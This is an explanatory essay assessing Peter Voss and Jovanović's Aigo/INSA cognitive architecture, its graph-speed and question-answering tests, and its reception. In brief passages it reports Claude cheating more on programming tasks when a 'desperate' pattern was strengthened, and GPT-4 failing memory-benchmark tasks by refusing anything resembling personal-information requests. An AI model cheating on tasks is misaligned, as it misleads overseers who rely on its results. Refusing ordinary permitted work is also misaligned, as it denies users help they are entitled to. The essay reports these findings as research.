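Voss and Jovanović think earlier cognitive architectures were too modular. Suppose someone mentions that Rover has died. The system has to understand the sentence, update Rover's record, infer that nobody needs to walk him and drop the plan to buy dog food. If language, memory, inference and planning were separate modules, each with its own store, they would have to keep exchanging and translating information. With a shared graph, one change is available to all of them at once.

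The graph also serves as short-term memory. In the 2002 design, activating one node partly activates its neighbors, and the activation then fades. Talk of rivers would partly activate the node for a river bank, so the system would pick the right meaning when it encounters "bank". On the podcast, Voss said the system can also tag each fact with its source and the time it was learned. A person can then check where a conclusion came from more directly than with an LLM.

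The drawback is that every part of the system depends on every other part. Voss and Jovanović admit that modular design is generally good engineering practice, and in 2002 Voss listed modularity and easier debugging among the advantages of designing a mind over evolving one.

A shared graph has to be fast, since every function constantly reads and updates it. The authors therefore rule out external databases and keep the whole graph in the computer's memory. To show the difference, they timed how long Aigo and Neo4j, a widely used graph database, took to find a node:

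| Lookups | Aigo | Neo4j |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0 ms | 6 ms |
| 1,000 | 1 ms | 838 ms |
| 1,000,000 | 446 ms | 747,017 ms |

At a million lookups, Aigo took about 0.45 microseconds for each and Neo4j about 0.75 milliseconds, so Aigo was almost 1,700 times faster. On the podcast, Voss claimed that his graph is a thousand times faster than "any graph database that's available", but the published test compared it only with Neo4j.

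The paper refers readers to its authors for the details. It does not give the hardware, the size of the graph, the query, whether Neo4j had an index for the items being looked up, or whether each lookup went to Neo4j as a separate request. The last of these could matter a great deal, because sending a request to another program and waiting for the reply can take far longer than the search itself. If that delay explains most of the gap, the test is evidence for keeping the graph inside the program but is weak evidence about Aigo's graph in particular. An ordinary hash table, a standard way of storing items by name, can also find an item in well under a microsecond.

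Even a fair and fully documented result would measure only retrieval. A phone directory on a fast computer can find any name instantly without learning or reasoning. Recognizing a new dog requires finding the stored vectors most like it, which is harder than fetching a node the program can already identify. Voss's 2002 figures are more relevant. His unoptimized prototype, running on a PC of the time, processed "several complex patterns per second" against more than a million stored features. The 2023 paper gives no comparable figure for Aigo.

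### Surprise, confusion and a curriculum

Voss and Jovanović want the system to supervise its own thinking. They borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thought (System 1) and slow, deliberate thought (System 2), though they see no sharp line between the two. In the 2002 design, a "probe" lets the system monitor its internal state and adjust settings such as how fast it learns and how much it explores. In his later essay, Voss describes a system that checks whether it understands each sentence it reads and whether the sentence contradicts its existing knowledge.

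The second paper adds "cognitive emotions", signals such as surprise, certainty, confusion and boredom. If Rover meowed, for instance, surprise could prompt the system to check whether it had the right animal. Boredom could prompt it to move on from a lesson it had already learned. Voss and Jovanović do not explain how the system would compute these signals.

LLMs have developed something similar without anyone designing it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion words. The "surprised" pattern spiked when a user asked for a review of an attached contract but had attached nothing. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made Claude cheat more often on programming tasks it could not complete honestly, and strengthening "calm" made it cheat less often. But Voss and Jovanović want signals that improve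 the system's thinking, and strengthening "desperate" made Claude's conduct worse.

Voss and Jovanović also want to teach the system with a carefully designed curriculum instead of a vast amount of text. The quality of the teaching material matters more than it does for an LLM, because later knowledge builds on earlier concepts. If the system learns early on that all animals have legs, it will have trouble with snakes and fish, and with any conclusions it has since drawn about them. Voss said on the podcast that much of his team is made up of "AI psychologists" with skills in linguistics, education and cognitive psychology, who work out what to teach and in what order. To check the general knowledge taken from LLMs, he would ask the same question in several ways and compare the answers with other sources.

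A system can fairly be taught from a curriculum, as children are, but it should be judged by how much it can learn after the lessons stop. Voss acknowledged that setting up the ontologies (organized sets of concepts) for the commercial version still took a lot of human labor.

### The roadmap and the missing parts

The second paper ends with a plan in three stages. To reach "High School" level, the developers would put vector learning back into the graph and add the ability to form concepts. They would teach the system to answer basic questions and then to use language well. The system would also learn actions and acquire knowledge semi-independently, checking several sources. "Graduate" level requires better vision and mouse control, a grasp of space and time, stronger metacognition, advanced problem solving and much more common knowledge. In the third stage, further improvements in independent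 learning, reasoning and capacity would produce full AGI.

Some steps are much larger than others. Reconnecting a camera is an engineering job, but "developing advanced language capabilities" occupied much of AI research for decades. Voss and Jovanović also do not specify a test that would show when the system had reached either level.

Voss and Jovanović acknowledge that Aigo lacked several features in 2023. Earlier prototypes had simulated vision, hearing and touch, but the commercial versions concentrated on text and speech, and the 2023 system no longer supported other kinds of input or output. It had no integrated low-level vectors, and it still relied on hand-written rules that the authors planned to turn into concepts the system could change itself. Voss later wrote in *The Secret is Out* that his team had removed the rules and restored vision.

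These gaps concern the core of the proposal. In 2002 Voss wrote that systems with human-defined concepts fail a key test of intelligence, and that a system must get its concepts through perception to ground them in reality. The 2023 version of Aigo had no vision and started with a few thousand general concepts supplied by its developers. "Abstraction/concept formation", the process meant to lead from Rover to dog to animal, was still on the list of features to add.

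## What evidence supports the proposal, and how was it received?

The 2023 version of Aigo could not yet form its own concepts, but it could store facts and answer questions about them. At the end of August 2023, Voss and Jovanović compared it on this task with GPT-4 and Claude 2. Aigo won by a wide margin, and the result is the main evidence in either paper that their approach works.

### The 419 statements

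Each system received 419 simple statements in English, some of which changed earlier ones, followed by 737 questions. In the paper's example, Tina wants a dog and a cat, but it turns out that she only wants a cat. A system that retains both statements may still answer that Tina wants a dog if it doesn't treat the second as replacing part of the first.

Aigo began with a few thousand general concepts, such as "person", "animal", "red" and "small". The two LLMs ran in their standard form. Voss and Jovanović accepted an answer if it was on topic, grammatical and correct "based on the correct source of information". The last column below gives the result closest to the reported one that a whole number of correct answers out of 737 could produce.

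| System | Context window | Reported score | Closest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aigo | Not applicable | 88.89% | 655 correct (88.87%) |
| Claude 2 | 100,000 tokens | 35.33% | 260 correct (35.28%) |
| GPT-4 | 8,000 tokens | Under 1% | 7 correct or fewer |

The percentages for Aigo and Claude 2 do not match any whole number of correct answers, even with half marks. Both would fit a set of 450 questions, with 400 and 159 correct, but the paper does not mention dropping any questions. An arithmetic slip would hardly matter, since Aigo leads by more than 50 percentage points, but if the authors left out questions, a reader would want to know which ones. The paper includes neither the statements nor the full set of questions, and refers readers to a company write-up and to the authors for details.

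GPT-4's score is weak evidence about how well it learns. Suppose each statement or question, together with the reply, takes 30 tokens. The statements then fill about 12,600 tokens, so GPT-4 would have lost the earliest third of them before the first question and the rest a few hundred questions later. But it should still have got some of the early questions right, so a score under 1% suggests something else went wrong too. One possibility is that GPT-4 refused to answer questions about what Tina wants. GoodAI, which develops AI agents, found that a later version of GPT-4 failed 5 of 13 tasks in its *LTM Benchmark* (2024), a test of long-term memory in conversation, because it refused almost anything that resembled a request for personal information. Voss and Jovanović write only that GPT-4 was "unable to perform the test".

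Claude 2's result is more informative because it shows that an LLM of 2023 could fail to use a fact that was in its context window. On the same assumption, the whole test takes about 35,000 tokens, well within Claude 2's limit, yet the model missed almost two-thirds of the questions.

How much credit Aigo deserves is less clear. Voss and Jovanović designed and scored the test themselves, although they write in the same paper that outsiders should ideally design such tests. The scoring rule leaves room for judgment, and they don't say how many people scored the answers or whether the scorers knew which system had given each one. Aigo's developers also knew what kinds of sentences it could handle.

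Even if the scoring were perfect, the test would support only part of the theory. The system that scored 88.89% had no integrated vectors and relied on hand-written rules, so the result shows that rules and a fast graph can turn simple sentences into facts and retrieve them. That is useful, and LLMs were bad at it. But as the paper describes it, the test doesn't require a system to form a new concept. A test of that could describe several unfamiliar animals from one group without naming the group, then check whether Aigo can work out which new animals belong to it.

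### A longer conversation

GoodAI's benchmark, as described in March 2024, is a single very long conversation. A virtual tester mixes many tasks together, so an agent may need information long after learning it, having talked about other things in between. In one task, the tester keeps changing its favorite color and later asks for the latest one, much as with Tina and her pets. In another, the agent learns ten facts about a fictional world and answers ten questions about them. In a harder task, three spies send cryptic messages at different times, and the agent has to combine them to work out when and where a secret meeting will be and what to bring.

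Claude 3 Opus did best. GoodAI called it a huge step up from Claude 2, which had mediocre results on the first version of the benchmark. Those earlier results give some independent support for Claude 2's low score in the Aigo test, but Claude 3 Opus's gain also shows how quickly an LLM's use of its context could improve without a new kind of architecture.

GoodAI also built two agents around GPT-4 that used only 8,000 tokens of context, the same as GPT-4 had in the Aigo test. Both agents had a searchable database of memories, and one also had a scratchpad for notes. The agents reached 92% of Claude 3 Opus's performance at 6% of the cost. The agent with the scratchpad was the only system to master the questions about the fictional world. GoodAI has a stake in these results, as Voss has in Aigo's, though it published its tests and data for others to check.

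Comparing Aigo with an LLM that had this kind of memory would have been fairer. The 419-statement test measures whether a system answers correctly, regardless of where it stores the facts. Voss could object that the LLM's knowledge sits in a database and the model itself has learned nothing, which is true but doesn't affect the score.

GoodAI's results favor Voss on one point. In the first version of the benchmark, GoodAI wiped each agent's memory between sets of tasks. In the second, it told the agents to forget what had gone before. GoodAI's own two agents then scored much lower on keeping a shopping list and a list of names, because items from earlier tests leaked into later ones. GoodAI concluded that agents need a way to handle outdated memories, preferably without deleting them. A graph that records when each fact was learned is well suited to this, because it can mark the link between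 Tina and the dog as outdated and still keep a record that she once wanted one.

In 2026, better memory still made a large difference to LLMs, as their results on the ARC-AGI-3 games showed. Repeating the Aigo test with a current model would take little work, since it uses only 419 sentences and 737 questions, but Voss mentions no rerun in his recent accounts of the project.

### Back to AGI

Voss describes what happened to Aigo in *The Secret is Out*. The post is undated, but he says in it that the current project began in late 2024, "just over a year ago", so he probably wrote it in late 2025 or early 2026. His previous AGI prototype produced impressive demonstrations in about 2019. The company then turned to call centers and added many hand-written rules about language, logic and business to make the product reliable quickly. Voss admits that this meant stepping into the narrow AI trap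 "with eyes wide open".

The product seems to have been useful. Voss says commercial versions of the technology have earned more than $100 million in revenue. In Boom Room's *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, an interview from about spring 2026, he said that the 1-800-Flowers group normally had to hire 3,000 people for two weeks around Valentine's Day, and that Aigo automated 90% of its customer chats. Customers do not usually pay for years for something that doesn't work, so in that respect the revenue is better evidence than a test the company scored itself. But it is evidence only for the version with the rules. Setting up the system for 1-800-Flowers took several hundred thousand dollars' worth of manual work, because it couldn't read the manuals and learn by itself.

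In the same interview, Voss proposed a test for AGI that uses almost the same example. A new call center worker reads the manuals, listens to some calls and then begins taking them, asking a supervisor when necessary. An AGI should learn a new job as easily. Voss said LLMs fall far short of this, and by his own description the commercial Aigo did too.

In late 2024 Voss paused the commercial business. His team removed the rules and specialized code, restored vision, and began teaching the system in roughly the order in which children learn, starting from the level of a three-year-old. The goal is a system that runs on one ordinary computer and can learn any cognitive job an educated remote worker could learn, with no more help or time than the worker would need. About half of the 12-person team write lessons and tests.

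Voss now calls the design INSA, for Integrated Neuro-Symbolic Architecture. The "neuro" part recognizes patterns even when the match is imperfect, and the "symbolic" part applies logic. For example, the first could recognize an oddly clipped poodle as a dog, and the second could then conclude that a "no dogs" sign applies to it. Early expert systems were brittle because they had logic but no such pattern recognition, and Voss thinks LLMs have the opposite weakness. INSA runs both parts on the same graph, whereas many other researchers connect separate programs.

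This is largely the 2023 proposal under a new name, with the same shared graph, vectors and metacognition. The name may also mislead, since "neuro" usually implies a neural network trained by backpropagation, which adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to an error. Voss doesn't use backpropagation. He lists simpler mechanisms, including pattern learning, prediction, association and imitation, but doesn't publish the algorithms in enough detail for anyone else to build the system.

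### Three, going on five

Voss claims in the post that the system has reached roughly the language and reasoning ability of a three- or four-year-old, after less than ten person-years of work and with no spending on cloud computing. The team was then working towards the level of a five-year-old. Voss writes that it checks each stage with its own benchmarks and "industry-standard cognitive tests", but he doesn't name those tests or give any scores. Neither the post nor the Boom Room interview mentions a test by anyone outside the company.

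According to the interview, the team runs more than 20,000 lines of tests on each new version to check that its answers are at least as good as before. When the team changes the learning algorithms or the lessons, it retrains the system from scratch, which takes between a few minutes and a couple of hours. This is an advantage in development, since large LLMs take far longer to retrain. But because the system is retrained from scratch after these changes, passing the tests doesn't show that one copy can keep learning for years, which Voss and Jovanović require of an AGI.

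Continual learning researchers already have measures that would help, including forward transfer, which Zheng and colleagues define in their survey. It is the average, over all tasks, of the difference between a system's score on a new task after learning the earlier ones and a fresh system's score after learning that task alone. If Aigo scored 70% on a lesson about money after two years' worth of earlier lessons, and a fresh copy taught only that lesson scored 40%, the forward transfer for the lesson would be 30 percentage points. Voss's whole curriculum is based on the idea that early concepts make later ones easier to learn. A team that can retrain its system in an hour could easily publish these figures.

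Voss estimates that about 50 more people could take the system to adult level in 18 to 24 months, or 75 to 100 person-years of additional work. In the interview he said he expected the system to reach the level of a college graduate in about 18 months if he got the money, and that he was looking for a partner for a first large round of investment. The forecast can't be tested until someone funds the work.

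He also writes that the project is "definitely not at a research stage" and that the remaining problems need only more engineers. His comments on AI coding tools make this harder to believe, because the work he describes sounds a lot like research. In the interview he praised the tools for code that people have written many times, but said that they made his own team perhaps 10% more productive, because nobody had written its kind of code before.

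### Podcasts and a skeptical blog

The ideas in the 2023 papers have spread mainly through interviews with Voss. Besides the podcasts already mentioned, he appeared on Eye on AI's *#141 Peter Voss Reveals the Future of Artificial General Intelligence* and on Keen On America, where he called LLMs a "dead end". Keen On America introduced him as the inventor of the term AGI, which overstates his role. Interviewers have generally been friendly. One of the Boom Room hosts found it "hard to believe" that investors weren't eager to take the opportunity.

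In these conversations Voss often compares AI with children. A child learns language from a few million words instead of trillions, and can recognize a giraffe after seeing one picture. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, whereas he puts the power needed for AI at 20 gigawatts. The power comparison is unfair because data centers on that scale serve huge numbers of people at once. The giraffe is a better example, though a child who sees one for the first time has already spent years looking at other animals. Children prove that efficient learning is possible, but only tests of Aigo can establish whether it learns in the same way.

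Criticism of the design is hard to find, and neither paper seems to have received a detailed published rebuttal. Most researchers have probably never felt the need to write one, because they cannot examine the system and it has no scores on the tests they use.

AGI Defence's *INSA versus English*, a short blog post from October 2025, is one exception. It asks how INSA would handle figurative language, such as "a bridge too far", and English words that have dozens of meanings. It also warns that if a machine translates instructions into its own internal form, ordinary people may not be able to check what it has understood. The post is informal and promotes a rival approach, but these are reasonable questions. The 419 simple statements don't answer the first. On the second, Voss could reply that a graph is at least easier to inspect than an LLM's weights. The blog also asks whether INSA contains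 ordinary artificial neural networks, which would seem to bring back the problem with incremental learning that Voss complains about. His later statement that the system does not use backpropagation partly answers that.

### The review of incremental learning

The two men had more success with a third paper. In *Towards Incremental Learning in Large Language Models*, Jovanovic and Voss (2024) reviewed attempts to make LLMs learn as they go. Unlike the 2023 papers, it later appeared in a journal, *Expert Systems*. They sorted the attempts into four families:

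- Continual learning trains a model on a sequence of tasks while trying to protect the old ones.
- Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks so that it can pick up another one quickly.
- Parameter-efficient learning leaves most of the weights alone and trains a small part of the model or a small addition to it.
- A mixture of experts sends each input to the parts of the model best suited to it.

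Jovanovic and Voss found that many of these methods do not update the core model and that none updates it incrementally in real time. Their examples show why progress is difficult. MELO, for instance, corrects a model's mistakes by storing small trained modules in an index and activating those that fit the current input. It worked well in experiments and needed little computation, but it grows with every new task. Another method combines many such modules in one model, but it performed worse as the researchers added more, up to 128.

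This is solid support for the complaint about frozen weights, at least as of 2024. But Voss made a much stronger claim in the Boom Room interview. He cited the review, which he said covered more than 200 papers, as evidence that systems trained by backpropagation or reinforcement learning can never learn incrementally. The review gives good reason for doubt because it lists many methods that have not succeeded, but it can't show that the next one will fail, and it ends with challenges and opportunities for further research. A developer can run backpropagation after every new sentence, but it is hard to do so without damaging what the model already knows, and methods differ in how much damage they do.

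Other researchers have used the review as a survey more than as an argument against LLMs. Zheng and colleagues, writing two months later, listed it among four recent surveys closely related to their own. They noted that all four omitted several areas they considered important, such as continual machine translation, and covered little about learning through search and tools. They did not take up the idea that a different kind of system should replace LLMs.

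### Allies who would keep the neural networks

Goertzel, like Voss, doubts that larger LLMs alone will lead to AGI, and writes in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that most people who worked on AGI never believed it. He thinks predicting the next token could perhaps produce general intelligence if resources were unlimited, but they aren't. He agrees with Voss that an AGI needs a broader cognitive architecture, but thinks transformers could be a key component of one, as long as they are not the main part. Voss would keep LLMs outside his system and use them as a source of general knowledge for it to check.

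Voss differs in a similar way from Belle and Marcus. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, they reject the idea that "scaling is all you need" and point to persistent problems with reliable symbolic reasoning in large models. They want to integrate neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which is close to how Voss describes INSA, but they call neuro-symbolic AI a "broad church" with many possible designs. Their argument could support an LLM that works with a separate logic program just as well as it supports INSA. To justify INSA, Voss must also show that the two kinds of processing need to share a single store of knowledge. Neither Goertzel's case for a broader architecture nor Belle and Marcus's case against scaling establishes this.
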